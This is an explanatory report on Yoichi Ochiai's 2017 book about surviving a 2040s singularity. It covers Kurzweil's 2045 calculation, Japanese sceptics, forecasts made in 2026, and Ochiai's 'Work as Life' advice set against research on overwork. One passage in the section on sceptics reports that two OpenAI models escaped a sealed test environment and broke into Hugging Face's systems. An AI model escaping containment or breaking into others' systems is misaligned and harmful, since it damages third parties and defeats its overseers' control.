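# Yoichi Ochiai's 2017 book on preparing for a singularity in the 2040s

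## The book, its author and its reception in Japan

*Survival Strategy for the Super-AI Age* is a short book of advice by Yoichi Ochiai (落合陽一), a Japanese media artist and researcher in human-computer interaction. Daiwa Shobo in Tokyo published it in March 2017. Japan's National Diet Library catalogues *超AI時代の生存戦略* (落合, 2017) with the subtitle 〈2040年代〉シンギュラリティに備える34のリスト, roughly "a list of 34 ways to prepare for the 〈2040s〉 singularity". The book is 197 pages long, which leaves fewer than six pages on average for each of the 34 items.

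The singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast to foresee. Some Japanese writers define it only as machines passing human intelligence, as Yasutaka Ueda (植田) does in *「ポスト・シンギュラリティ」の「おそ松さん」的ライフスタイル*, a conference paper on the easygoing life people might lead afterwards. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI (汎用AI in Japanese), is an AI that can do most of the mental tasks people can do. The exact threshold is a matter of judgment. The economist Tomohiro Inoue (井上), in *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*, sets it at an AI that can handle nearly everything an average worker does on a personal computer.

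According to the summary in the national library's catalogue, Ochiai uses the book to discuss how people will live and work in the age of AI, what their daily habits will be, and which "keywords of the future", skills and attitudes they will need. The national library shelves it under artificial intelligence, while the Tokyo Metropolitan Central Library's list for its 2017 display *「脱近現代 多様性のある世界のために」 関連展示* puts it among general essays on society. If the summary is accurate, general essays on society is the better category, because the book is more about how readers should act than about the technology.

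The book's talk of survival suited a time of concern about AI and jobs. In 2015 the Nomura Research Institute, working with Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated that AI and robots could replace 49% of Japan's workforce. In April 2016 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry forecast 7.35 million fewer jobs by fiscal 2030 if the country did nothing, and 1.61 million fewer if it reformed regulation and education and got companies to work across industries. Kaneo Inoue (井上) sets out these figures in *AI 時代を見据えたキャリア教育の考察*, a research note on careers education. He also quotes a government council's August 2016 plans for the next school curriculum, which include a footnote on the suggestion that AI will overtake humanity in 2045. People who read Ochiai's book in spring 2017 had probably already heard the word "singularity" used to describe a threat to jobs.

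### Ochiai in 2017

Ochiai, born in 1987, was 29 when the book appeared. He had finished his doctorate at the University of Tokyo early, in 2015, with a thesis on making graphics out of sound fields. That year he also founded Pixie Dust Technologies, which develops ways to control sound and other waves, and became an assistant professor at the University of Tsukuba, where he set up his own laboratory. By September 2017 he was also an assistant to the university's president.

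Ochiai was exhibiting as an artist throughout this period. His own list of shows includes "Japanese Technium", made with his laboratory, which ran from 28 April to 27 May 2017. It also includes an appearance that September at Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival in Linz, Austria, whose theme that year was artificial intelligence. According to a biographical note from February 2017, people called him a "modern-day wizard", and two government schemes for unusual talent had selected him. The note accompanies his column *ユビキタスからディジタルネイチャーへ* (落合, 2017) in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan.

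The column is a good guide to his research. His laboratory was using lasers and ultrasound to draw images that people could feel as well as see. It was also machining wood and metal finely enough for light to pass through, and trying to steer people's bodies with visual cues and muscle signals. This work is inventive, but it is not closely related to machine learning, and even less so to labour economics, so his dates and job forecasts deserve the weight of a well-informed technologist's opinion, and probably no more.

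On 1 December 2017, nine months after the book came out, Ochiai resigned as assistant professor and returned to the same university as an associate professor heading a new research platform. He gave up his state university salary, raised money from companies and had his own firm pay him. He described the arrangement as the first attempt of its kind at a Japanese national university, and said it allowed him to pay the students who worked in the laboratory. Yasuo Tanabe recounts the change in a university paper on AI and employment, *ＡＩ、ＩｏＴ時代の雇用大ミスマッチにどう対応するか* (田邉, 2019), and interprets it as Ochiai's decision to carry the risk himself.

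### Digital Nature and the neighbouring books

Most of what Ochiai writes is based on an idea he calls Digital Nature, a world in which computers are so widespread that they form part of the natural environment. Audible's author page for Ochiai (落合陽一) summarizes the idea as one in which "computation and nature fuse into an indivisible whole".

In the February 2017 column, Ochiai presents this world as the stage after ubiquitous computing. He compares it with the "calm technology" of the American computer scientist Mark Weiser, who wanted machines to recede into the background of daily life. Ochiai expects a more drastic change. He argues that as virtual reality, connected devices and AI develop, people will lose the ability to tell virtual things from material ones, and he thought in 2017 that they were already starting to lose the ability to tell a conversation with a program from one with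 a person. The human-centred outlook would then give way to a hybrid of humans and machines. None of this depends on machines overtaking people in a particular year. The publicity for his 2018 book on the subject presented the singularity as only one element of the "new nature", so it is a little surprising that the 2017 book has a decade on its cover.

The idea had first reached general readers in *魔法の世紀* (落合, 2015), "The Century of Magic", published by Planets in November 2015. In it, Ochiai calls the twentieth century the century of images, because mass media dominated it, and the present one the century of magic, because computers have turned everything around us into black boxes whose workings we cannot see. The last chapter is titled "Digital Nature", a phrase he had already chosen as the name of his laboratory. Shogakukan then published *これからの世界をつくる仲間たちへ* ("To My Fellow Builders of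 the World to Come") in April 2016.

Ochiai followed his 2017 survival book with *日本再興戦略* (落合, 2018), "A Strategy for Japan's Revival", which Gentosha published on 31 January 2018. Later that year he published *Digital Nature*, again with Planets, and a book with the entrepreneur Takafumi Horie, in the style of an illustrated guide, about jobs ten years in the future. The 2017 book thus falls between a theory of media and a programme for the nation, and addresses the smaller question of what one person should do.

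### What is known of the reception

There is little evidence of how Japanese readers received this book. Web searches found no press reviews, reader ratings, scholarly citations or publisher's page for it, and no sales or reprint figures. The searches did not cover newspaper archives or foreign editions, so short notices from 2017 or a translation may well exist.

Noriko Arai's *Artificial Intelligence vs. Children Who Can't Read Textbooks* (2018), which also concerns what AI means for ordinary Japanese people, appeared eleven months after Ochiai's book. Its publisher says it has sold more than 300,000 copies and won a 2019 Business Book Award. Strong sales are usually publicized, so the lack of any comparable claim for Ochiai's book is weak evidence that it did less well, but not that it failed.

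A library handout survives from 2017. On 30 September that year, Ochiai gave a lecture at the Tokyo Metropolitan Central Library, in a series for business audiences, on moving beyond modernity towards a more diverse world. The library displayed his books along with magazines in which he had appeared. *Survival Strategy* heads the list of books only because the librarians ordered his own books from newest to oldest and it was the latest. Two of Japan's main business weeklies featured him in the weeks after its publication, with four pages in *Toyo Keizai* on 8 April and two in *Diamond* on 22 April. The current-affairs magazine *Sapio* also gave him four pages in its April issue, and the weekly *AERA* had given him six in early March.

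Some of these items may have been about the book, but the handout lists only dates and page numbers, and Ochiai's exhibition, which opened in Tokyo at the end of April, could equally have drawn the journalists. He was also in the press regularly well before the book came out. Of the fifteen magazine items on display, nine date from between April 2016 and January 2017. Most likely, the book benefited from his existing reputation, and the magazines would have written about him that spring in any case.

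Ochiai's wider fame grew quickly afterwards, but through a different book. In June 2018 he spoke to about 1,400 people at a forum run by the computer company Fujitsu. Fujitsu Journal's *【落合陽一×富士通】「均質化された自分」から脱皮せよ* (2018) describes his session as by far the most popular of some 120. It introduces him through *A Strategy for Japan's Revival*, which it calls a big hit, and the organisers adapted that title for the session's theme, a "strategy for corporate revival". Ochiai told the audience that mass media and modern schooling had worked better in Japan than anywhere else, because a growing country gains from giving everyone the same information and education. With the population now falling, he said, Japan had to free itself from that sameness.

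Tanabe's paper is the fullest response to Ochiai's writing among the academic papers of these years, but it too concerns other books. Tanabe lists three of Ochiai's books in his references, *Digital Nature*, *A Strategy for Japan's Revival* and the book with Horie, but not *Survival Strategy*, although his subject is how people should cope with AI at work. He admires Ochiai's careful footnotes and finds him unusually calm and objective on the future of jobs, whereas Horie sets out to provoke. But he seriously objects to the prediction in *Digital Nature* that society will split into people who live on something like a basic income and do short, simple work directed by machines, and people who use machines to launch new ventures. Tanabe thinks this is too simple and doubts that it adequately addresses inequality or the needs of old people.

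Tanabe reports that opinion of Ochiai himself was divided. The confidence that made his books persuasive could strike people as arrogance, and so could his handling of the mass media. Tanabe also mentions favourable reviews and high scores on Amazon, but he gives no counts and does not link the remark to the 2017 book, so it cannot be used to measure how readers rated *Survival Strategy*.

Two other papers from about the same time discuss the same subjects as the 2017 book without using it. Kazuhiko Fuji (藤, 2017), in *汎用AI時代を福音に変える「美意識革命」のすすめ*, a paper for a government-backed economic research institute, surveys what would remain for people to do once AGI had taken most jobs. He draws on about ten Japanese books from 2016 and 2017 to describe which work will vanish and what will still set human beings apart. These include one by the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu and one by Takahiro Suzuki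 whose title means "The Disappearance of Work", but not Ochiai's.

Kaneo Inoue's failure to mention Ochiai is more significant, because a list of survival strategies ought to be most useful in careers education. For practical guidance he uses a translated American book by Thomas Davenport and Julia Kirby. They sort a worker's options into five "steps", which range from taking on the broad judgements that a machine cannot make to finding a specialism too narrow to be worth automating. Inoue praises this scheme for a systematic view that comparable books lack. Two papers are a small sample, and scholars often ignore popular advice books. Still, in a crowded market, Ochiai's book seems to have had little influence on people writing seriously about its subject.

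Ochiai returned to the theme in a 2018 talk on how to live in the age of super AI. A listener's notes on the talk survive in nishio's *White collar workers are agrarian*. Ochiai compared office workers to farmers, who carry out set tasks for a wage that comes later, and urged his audience to hunt bears. By this he meant earning money from what they love, taking up goals as they suddenly appear, and treating AI as a weapon for the hunt. His model was the *matagi*, the traditional hunters of northern Japan, and he was still using it in 2026, when he published the book *Matagi Drive*.

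## Where the 2040s date comes from and how it stands now

The subtitle is the only firm evidence of what Ochiai says about the date. It names a decade but gives no year or probability, and the entries at the National Diet Library and the Tokyo Metropolitan Central Library contain no definition of the event or reason for the date. Ochiai may well defend the date in the book, but a decade on the cover of an advice book seems meant more to frame the advice than to state a forecast he had worked out himself. He very probably had in mind 2045, the year that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed in 2005 and that many Japanese readers would have recognized by 2017.

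### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence and people to begin merging with them, but he calls this stage only "the precursor". The singularity comes later, when machines redesign themselves too quickly for a person without enhancements to follow. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* fairly complains that this definition is vaguer than the older one, in which the word meant the arrival of superintelligent machines. Kurzweil's year marks a degree of change, so choosing it requires a judgment about how much change is enough.

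Kurzweil arrived at the date by estimating computing power. The forecasting group AI Impacts reconstructs the argument from his book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He estimates that one human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second (a 1 followed by 16 zeros). He rounds the world's population up to ten billion, which gives 10²⁶ for all living human brains together. He then assumes that the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, and multiplies the computing power that $1,000 will buy by a billion to get the total.

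| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Computing power added each year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| All living human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Machines added, relative to brains | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

Kurzweil considers the changes of the early 2030s too mild to count as a singularity and those of the mid-2040s profound enough. AI Impacts finds the reason unclear, since by the early 2030s the world would already be adding the equivalent of all human brainpower every year. The choice of threshold is the weakest step in the argument. The figure of a billion does not come from any theory of when change becomes impossible to follow, and a threshold of a thousand would have put the singularity in the 2030s using the same data.

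The top row of the table also assumes faster growth than Kurzweil usually quotes. He says that the computing power a given sum buys doubles about every year, which makes a thousandfold gain in ten years and a billionfold gain in thirty. The table shows a billionfold gain in about fourteen years, which requires the doubling time to fall below six months. Elsewhere he gives a higher starting point, with $1,000 buying a thousand brains' worth of computing by 2030. Yearly doubling from there would give about 3 × 10²³ calculations per second in 2045, and machines would outdo brains by a factor of about three million. That lead is about 300 times smaller than the one he uses to define the date.

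Errors in the other figures matter less because the growth is exponential. With yearly doubling, a tenfold mistake about spending shifts the date by little more than three years. Kurzweil mentions estimates of the brain's power a hundred times lower than his own, which would make the date nearly seven years earlier. AI Impacts also points out that he compares the machines built in one year with all the brains alive, when he should count every machine in use. The group thinks the difference is probably small if hardware lasts only a few years.

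Fast hardware alone does not produce intelligence, because a computer also needs the right software. Kurzweil accepts this, calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and in Edge's *The Singularity* he grants that the software is the more controversial part. He proposed to develop it by reverse-engineering the brain. Scanning tools were doubling in resolution every year, and researchers had modelled a couple of dozen brain regions. He expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and human-level AI by the end of that decade. But as AI Impacts notes, he never compared the pace of software and hardware progress in years, so he assumed that the two would arrive together.

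The mid-2020s passed without a working model of the whole brain. Today's AI learned from huge quantities of data instead, so Kurzweil's prediction for the end of the 2020s may prove right for partly the wrong reason. He has scored his own past predictions as 86% accurate, but outside assessors have given him lower marks, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

### How the date spread in Japan

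Kurzweil's book came out in Japanese in 2007, but the date took several years to catch on. The physicist Takuya Matsuda helped popularize it with a 2013 book on the "2045 problem", then presented it at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind* (Matsuda, 2014). Kurzweil had predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be mistaken for a person. Matsuda's summary instead gives 2029 as the year when AI becomes conscious, which is a much bigger claim.

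In January 2015 the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, where Ochiai would publish his Digital Nature column two years later, ran a special issue on whether the singularity was thirty years away. In the preface, Masahiko Tsukamoto of Kobe University quotes Kurzweil's calculation and argues that once machines are cleverer than people, they will do the science themselves and could solve seemingly hopeless problems within a few years. He complains that people in Japan hardly knew the idea, that the country spent almost nothing on it, and that the government had left it out of its long-term science strategy. He also acknowledges that many scholars reject the date.

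Masayuki Hiroguchi of Ricoh Japan was much less cautious in the same issue. He considered the singularity's arrival beyond dispute because America and Europe were racing towards it, which is a poor argument, since racing towards a goal does not mean it can be reached. He called it humanity's last revolution and warned that a country that lost would get no second chance. Ochiai's title applies similar language of survival to the individual. Hiroguchi also listed problems that a superintelligence might one day work on, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A proof made with AI settled the question in November 2026, nineteen years before the date on Hiroguchi's chart.

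Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), an article from the advertising group Dentsu, suggests that few people would have reacted to the number 2045 in 2013, but that many more probably would by November 2015. In July 2018 Tsukasa Makino, a researcher at an insurance company's institute, gave a talk on the singularity to a communications ministry panel on technology strategy.

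At a business event in August 2016, the economist Tomohiro Inoue forecast AGI for around 2030, another date then in circulation. Hitachi's *「人工知能の経済学」視点で考える第4次産業革命* reports his reasoning. He saw two routes. One was to copy the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections into software. The other, called "whole-brain architecture", was to build a separate learning program for each part of the brain and join them together. He expected the second to be the one that succeeded by about 2030. Koichi Takahashi, who was helping to build it, told the same audience that nobody had yet proved the approach would work. He also thought better computers and software alone would never lead to the singularity, and that researchers would have to learn how living things process information.

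Inoue was forecasting AGI, which most of these writers would place well before the singularity, but the two were easy to confuse. In another of his papers on life after the singularity, Ueda puts the singularity itself in 2030. So Ochiai, writing for the general public in 2017, had two popular dates to choose from, and his subtitle uses the later one.

Inoue looks back on his 2016 forecast in the slides on the future of work that also contain his definition of AGI, which are undated but cite work from 2026. He recalls predicting AGI for about 2030, with explosive growth, serious unemployment and a need for a basic income. His timeline has changed little. It still has AGI at "around 2030?", with general-purpose robots and superintelligence some time in the 2030s, but he now expects AGI to develop from AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by themselves. His definition of AGI may also have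 become easier to meet. In 2016 the discussion was about a machine that would surpass a human mind, whereas he now requires one that can do most of an average worker's computer tasks.

### Two Japanese sceptics

Noriko Arai, a mathematician at the National Institute of Informatics, rejected the idea of a singularity altogether in her 2018 bestseller. Its second chapter, "Singularity is Science Fiction", ends with a section called "The Singularity Will Never Come". The chapter argues that reading comprehension and common sense are barriers for AI, and that it cannot understand meaning. Much of her evidence came from a program she had been developing since 2011 to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. It failed to do so, but according to Arai's publisher it passed the exams of well-known private universities. It scored 57.1 on the scale Japanese schools use, where 50 is average, which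 would put it ahead of about three-quarters of candidates. Arai therefore took AI seriously as a rival for jobs, because it could compete without understanding anything.

The exam result is now weak evidence about the limits of AI. It showed how far the methods of the 2010s could go, and an AI that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis has gone well beyond any entrance exam. Perhaps such a machine does not understand its own proof, but in that case the work did not require understanding, and the lack of it is no reason to think that machines will never overtake people at such work.

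Toru Nishigaki's objection is more philosophical and harder to test. In *Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, a sympathetic review of Nishigaki's 2018 book, Yamamoto explains that the objection depends on a distinction between machines and living things, under which AI can only appear autonomous. People set a machine's operating rules from outside and can, at least in principle, inspect them. A living thing changes its own rules as it adapts, and also changes how it changes them, in ways no outside observer can fully predict.

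Nishigaki also finds a contradiction in Kurzweil's plan. Human brains are imperfect, so he sees no reason why copying them should lead to superhuman knowledge. He is also unimpressed by Google's experiment in which a network learned to recognize cats, because he thinks it only sorted images by appearance. He observes that *hamachi* and *buri* in a Japanese supermarket are the same fish, and that shoppers tell them apart by whether it was farmed or wild, so the concept depends on more than looks. He would not expect a network of many specialized AIs to do better, since people would still have written its instructions.

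Later progress answers the part about copying. A system can start from human writing and find a result no human had found. A mathematical proof is a clear case because others can check it. The distinction between machines and living things still holds, but it is no longer much help in estimating dates. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) recounts the incident. Nishigaki could reply that the models were still following rules from outside, and he would be right by his definition, but that would not make the break-in less serious for Hugging Face.

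Inoue accepts a view close to Nishigaki's but keeps his own forecast. He argues that today's AI, which does not copy the brain, basically lacks human will, experience and judgement of value, though it can imitate all three with enough data. That imitation may be enough for an economist who wants to know when machines will do most office work.

Nishigaki's social criticism holds up better because it concerns how people use the idea of the singularity and applies whatever the predicted date. He feared that the singularity would become a "new mystical story" for people with little else to hope for, and that whoever controlled the machines could present their output as the word of an oracle. He proposed using computers to strengthen human intelligence instead.

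### The date beside the forecasts of 2026

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, Kurzweil again expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity around 2045, but the description of the singularity has changed. An unimpressed 2024 review in Publishers Weekly presents it as the point where people merge with technology by connecting their brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. In 2005 he had treated that merger as the precursor to the singularity.

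Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will reach particular abilities. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. The update says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are right, Ochiai's 2040s date for machines overtaking people is far too late.

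The best support for the 2040s date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports when the panel expected AI to outperform strong professionals, those at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a proven forecasting record) said 2047. The milestone is demanding because it would be delayed if AI fell short in even one occupation. The panel answered in April and May, before much of the year's progress, so its dates may already be too late.

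Several people who build AI say that the singularity has already begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), published in August, defines it as the moment when machines start to speed up their own evolution, and quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saying we are in its "foothills". In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund audience in Bangkok to expect rapid change. He thinks it is evident that "we're in the early stages" (Clark, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026). All of them have a professional stake in the claim, and Clark acknowledges his.

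People use the word "singularity" loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that we were "in the singularity". In December, according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), he said we were "on the eve" of it. Sanders points out that the term has no agreed threshold, which makes it almost impossible to say that anyone's date is wrong. If governments imposed the limits Altman wants on how far and how fast AI may improve itself, the later forecasts would become more plausible.

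Some people are still sceptical. In his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI remains a normal technology in its effects unless a break such as self-improving AI occurs, so his view does not yet give a date for the singularity.

The 2040s are therefore a late date for AI that matches people at most mental work, a reasonable one for AI that beats good professionals in every desk job, and still the date Kurzweil gives for the merger of people and machines. It is unclear from the subtitle which of these Ochiai meant. He may also have changed his mind since. Searches found no later statement from him on timing, but they covered only a small part of his books, talks and broadcasts, so they could easily have missed one.

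## The 34 prescriptions for work and life

Searches found no table of contents, extract or reader's notes for the book, so this report cannot describe any of its 34 prescriptions (numbered pieces of advice). The national library's summary mentions only life, work and daily habits.

Ochiai gave plenty of advice on the same subjects in 2018, though, in his book with Takafumi Horie, in *A Strategy for Japan's Revival*, and in his talk on hunting bears. Readers and listeners wrote some of it down. People rarely change their views on how to live within a year, so much of this advice was probably in the 2017 book too, but any particular item may not have been.

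### The case for changing yourself

Ochiai's book with Horie divides work between people and machines according to who sets the goal. Dentsu-ho's review reports that people easily outperform machines when nobody has decided in advance what to do, because computers don't want to do anything. Machines take the tasks that someone can specify. The review does not say which of the two men wrote this passage, but the idea matches what Ochiai was telling audiences that year.

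Most of the examples are jobs that would change rather than disappear. A sports coach would leave AI to spot a tired player or measure the spin on a ball, and would concentrate on motivating the team. Carers would have safer electric wheelchairs and more time to talk to patients. Drones would take over security guards' patrols, and the guards would run to the source of any alert. AI would help doctors choose among tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, but doctors would still treat and operate, and they would take over when a disease was too rare for there to be much data. Horie expects a harsher change once AI has "hands", because almost all simple manual labour would then disappear.

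Ochiai considers learning to use AI insufficient and wants each worker to have some "irreplaceable value" as well, presumably because everyone else will have the same tools. Kazuhiko Fuji argues something similar about knowledge in his paper on AGI. The management writer Peter Drucker predicted in 1969 that knowledge would become a form of capital by about 2025, but Fuji thinks it will be a commodity after AGI. Workers who can't rely on their skill with AI or their knowledge still have their own interests, which are the starting point for Ochiai's advice.

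The argument that machines cannot compete because they want nothing is too quick, since a person can direct a machine that has no wishes. If someone turns a love of old railway timetables into a paid research service, anyone who notices the income can use an AI to offer the same thing. The hobbyist is protected only while the market is too small to be worth a rival's trouble, and cheap AI makes smaller markets worth entering. The narrow specialism that Davenport and Kirby recommend has the same weakness. A customer's attachment to a particular person is harder to copy, so the advice is stronger if "irreplaceable" refers to that attachment.

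### Niches, play and bears

The book with Horie tells readers to start from a hobby, finding something nobody else is interested in and immersing themselves in it until play becomes work. Personal enthusiasm leads people to subjects few others would choose and presumably keeps them going until they can earn money from it. The internet then makes it easier to find customers.

The review's examples of new occupations are influencers and YouTubers, who depend on social media and fast connections. These examples only partly support the advice. YouTubers show that people can earn money from play, but their job has topped rankings of popular careers, so it is hardly a niche any more.

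In his talk, Ochiai gave another reason for the same advice. According to nishio's notes, he thought set tasks cause stress and festivals release it. Long weekends perhaps do the same for office workers. He thought the real cure was the bear hunt, or paid work that people enjoy, because it would leave less stress to release.

He also suggested starting a second job, or a favourite project, with zero marginal cost, meaning it costs almost nothing to serve one more customer. A recorded course or a piece of software would qualify. Someone can start this kind of work in the evenings without borrowing much, and it can grow without taking more time. But rivals can also serve everyone at no extra cost, so the best product may take most of the market, which is another reason to choose a small market.

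Ochiai recommended forming teams of several people, modelled on the *matagi* hunters, to find and solve problems in society. The hard part is how to find the problems and organise the team, which the notes leave as questions.

Working like a hunter, as Ochiai advises, often brings in nothing. A salaried job may be dull, but it pays every month, and someone with rent to pay and no savings cannot go long without income. Ochiai was unusually well placed to take his own advice because he had a company that could pay him when he gave up his university salary at the end of 2017.

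The 2018 material gives no advice on caring for the body, although that would be an obvious subject for the "daily habits" in the 2017 book. Sleep, at least, matters a good deal to whether the rest of Ochiai's advice is sound.

### Work as Life

Work as Life is Ochiai's alternative to work-life balance. He does not separate work from private life, so there is little need to decide how many hours each should get. nishio (2018), who admits to having misunderstood the idea at first, explains it most fully in *work as life*, a page of notes on *A Strategy for Japan's Revival*. In nishio's revised reading, the useful distinction is between what is stressful and what is not. A Sunday spent on a favourite project may be more restful than one spent on chores.

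It is unclear how much of this is Ochiai's wording and how much is nishio's proposal, but it is the best defence of the idea. nishio had absorbed the belief that days off are for resting, but came to think that being unable to do the work you care about is itself stressful. The notes link this to the Zeigarnik effect, the tendency to remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. If a half-solved problem will stay in your head all weekend, spending an hour solving it may do you more good than following a rule against working.

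In *私のワークライフバランス* ("My Work-Life Balance"), Shuntaro Aoki (青木, 2024), a psychologist at Fukushima Medical University, describes what such a life might look like. Researchers already travel to conferences and meetings, so they can work on the way and in spare hours, talk to the people they meet and enjoy the local food. Aoki's family likes to travel, and he thinks Work as Life could help all of them follow their own interests and still spend time together. His version does not put work first. He says the right balance differs from person to person, and he is still looking for his own.

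### Does it excuse overwork?

The book came out five months after the authorities recognized the suicide of Matsuri Takahashi, a new recruit at the advertising company Dentsu, as a death from overwork. Ueda recalls in his conference paper that another Dentsu employee, Ichiro Oshima, had killed himself in 1991, also at 24. Oshima's family won their case in the Supreme Court in 2000, but Ueda thinks conditions at the company had not changed sixteen years later. The enthusiastic review of Ochiai and Horie's book in Dentsu-ho, with its talk of pushing play until it becomes work, is uncomfortable to read because a Dentsu copywriter wrote it.

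Ochiai calls long hours on tasks set by somebody else stressful, so an employer who quoted him to justify them would be misusing him. But many employees cannot choose which kind of work they get. nishio concedes that for people who already have more stressful work than they can manage, a day off is a rare chance to recover, and happily working through it may seem like madness.

A contributor to *burnout*, a page of collected remarks, says from experience that working a lot is painful without discretion over the work and interesting with it. The contributor concludes that workers must first fight to get some. Ochiai's advice is useful mainly to people who already have that discretion, such as academics, artists and company founders. For everyone else, the advice amounts to taking a second job in the hope of eventually leaving the first.

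People with plenty of discretion over their work can still overwork, argues Tomohiro Takami (高見, 2020), a researcher at the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, in *現代日本における「働きすぎ」の所在*, a paper on where overwork now occurs in Japan. He wants more discussion of work intensity, the risks of flexible working and how people manage their own hours. He thinks cutting overtime is not enough, and also calls for control of workloads and protected time for rest and private life. Work as Life removes the usual signal to stop, the end of the working day, and enjoying the work makes tiredness easier to ignore.

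Sleep provides the strongest evidence that working hours matter even when the work is pleasant. People in Japan sleep less than those in any other member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to *日本における「休み方・働き方」の課題と改善策*, a May 2026 article on rest and work from Takami's institute. The article says that the brain needs eight hours of sleep and that a lack of sleep can impair thinking as much as alcohol does. It also cites Japanese research in which companies became more profitable when they used digital technology to shorten working hours and let their staff sleep.

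The article blames the low overtime premium of 25%, which makes long hours cheaper for companies than new technology, and proposes raising it to 50%. Its ideal day for an average person has eight hours each of work, sleep and leisure, which is almost the opposite of Work as Life. But it also favours flexible hours and leave that people can take by the hour, and both would suit Ochiai's readers.

nishio has since become more hostile to limits on hours. An addition to the notes from October 2023 treats the belief that people would be happier if they worked less as a "harmful meme", and gives the decline of Japanese research as an example of the damage. It also complains about a rule, due the following April, that would require permission for more than 960 hours of overtime a year. That is 80 hours a month, or about four extra hours every working day. Someone who worked that much and slept for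 eight hours would have four hours left for meals, travel and everything else. This is a weak case against limits, however much a researcher enjoys the research.

A column in the health ministry's *第24回過労死等防止対策推進協議会 全体版資料*, papers for its council on preventing deaths from overwork, may help explain why the idea divides people. The columnist, who studies overwork, often asks lecture audiences for the opposite of work. The most common answer in Japan is "rest", while in Europe it is "play" and nobody has answered "rest". The columnist thinks this is because Japanese people see work as tiring. Lecture audiences are not a proper survey, but if this explanation is right, Ochiai is addressing a real problem by trying to make work more like play. He still needs a way to protect rest, and a fixed minimum of sleep would be a simple one.

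### Whether the advice needs a singularity

Very little of this advice depends on machines overtaking people. The coaches and carers in the book with Horie work alongside AI that is good at particular tasks. The internet was already helping people with unusual interests find customers, and assigned tasks were stressful long before computers. A salaried worker with a marketable hobby could still have followed most of the advice if AI had stopped improving in 2018.

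A real singularity would make the advice less useful. Machines that surpassed people at most things would presumably also be better at finding and filling neglected niches. Making a living from a niche also depends on most other people still having ordinary incomes. In his longer paper, *人工知能の進化がもたらす「おそ松さん」の価値観と生き方*, Ueda cites Tomohiro Inoue's forecast that only a tenth of people will have work once AGI has spread. Ueda dates this to 2030 in one passage and to 2045 in another. The other nine-tenths would have plenty of time for hobbies but no wages to pay for one another's.

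Inoue himself proposes a basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. In his slides on the future of work, he warns that demand might fall so far behind supply that the economy would sink into a deep deflationary slump. People cannot fix a general shortage of demand through individual effort.

### Ueda's life without work

Ueda also relies on a basic income. His model for living on one is *Osomatsu-san*, a hit late-night cartoon about six grown-up brothers who have no jobs and live off their parents. The eldest spends his days gambling and drinking. Ueda thinks that once AI does the necessary work, people with a basic income could live rather like this, with more culture, art and travel. He wants Japan to reform rest and play instead of imposing the same reform of working practices on everyone.

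Many Japanese would object that people who do not work should not eat. Ueda replies that Japan's reputation for diligence is partly a modern myth. Townspeople in the Edo period, before 1868, reportedly cared more about entertainment than people do today. The Meiji government that followed wanted a rich country with a strong army and used compulsory schooling and conscription to teach punctuality and hard work.

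He tries to show the benefits with an economist's diagram, in which shorter hours help both people who now work too long and those who had given up on leisure altogether. The diagram contains no data, and it treats work purely as a burden. Someone who had achieved Work as Life and enjoyed the job would have little to gain from Ueda's reform.

Ueda and Ochiai both think highly of play, and both look for something that machines will lack. Ochiai thinks it is the wish to do something. Ueda suggests it may be weakness, because people dither and lose their tempers, and nobody interested in efficiency would program an AI to do the same. They disagree about who should bear the risk. Ochiai expects people to make money from play, which leaves those who can't in trouble. Ueda wants the state to provide enough for everyone, and says openly that this would let life's losers survive too.

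That makes Ueda's plan kinder, but nobody can adopt it alone. As he reports in the longer paper, 76.9% of Swiss voters rejected a basic income of 2,500 francs a month in 2016. He proposes funding Japan's with revenue from AGI and robots, so the technology has to arrive first. An employee with a free evening can try Ochiai's advice at once. Fuji thinks a basic income would be very hard to introduce in Japan because the belief that people must earn their keep is so deeply rooted. If Japan did introduce one, Ochiai's advice would be much safer to follow, since people would no longer lose their livelihood if a venture failed.

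## How the near-term claims look in 2026

Searches turned up no predictions from Ochiai's 2017 book itself on office automation, machine translation, headsets or anything else. Many Japanese writers in 2017 expected AI to take office jobs, but it would be unfair to judge Ochiai by their predictions.

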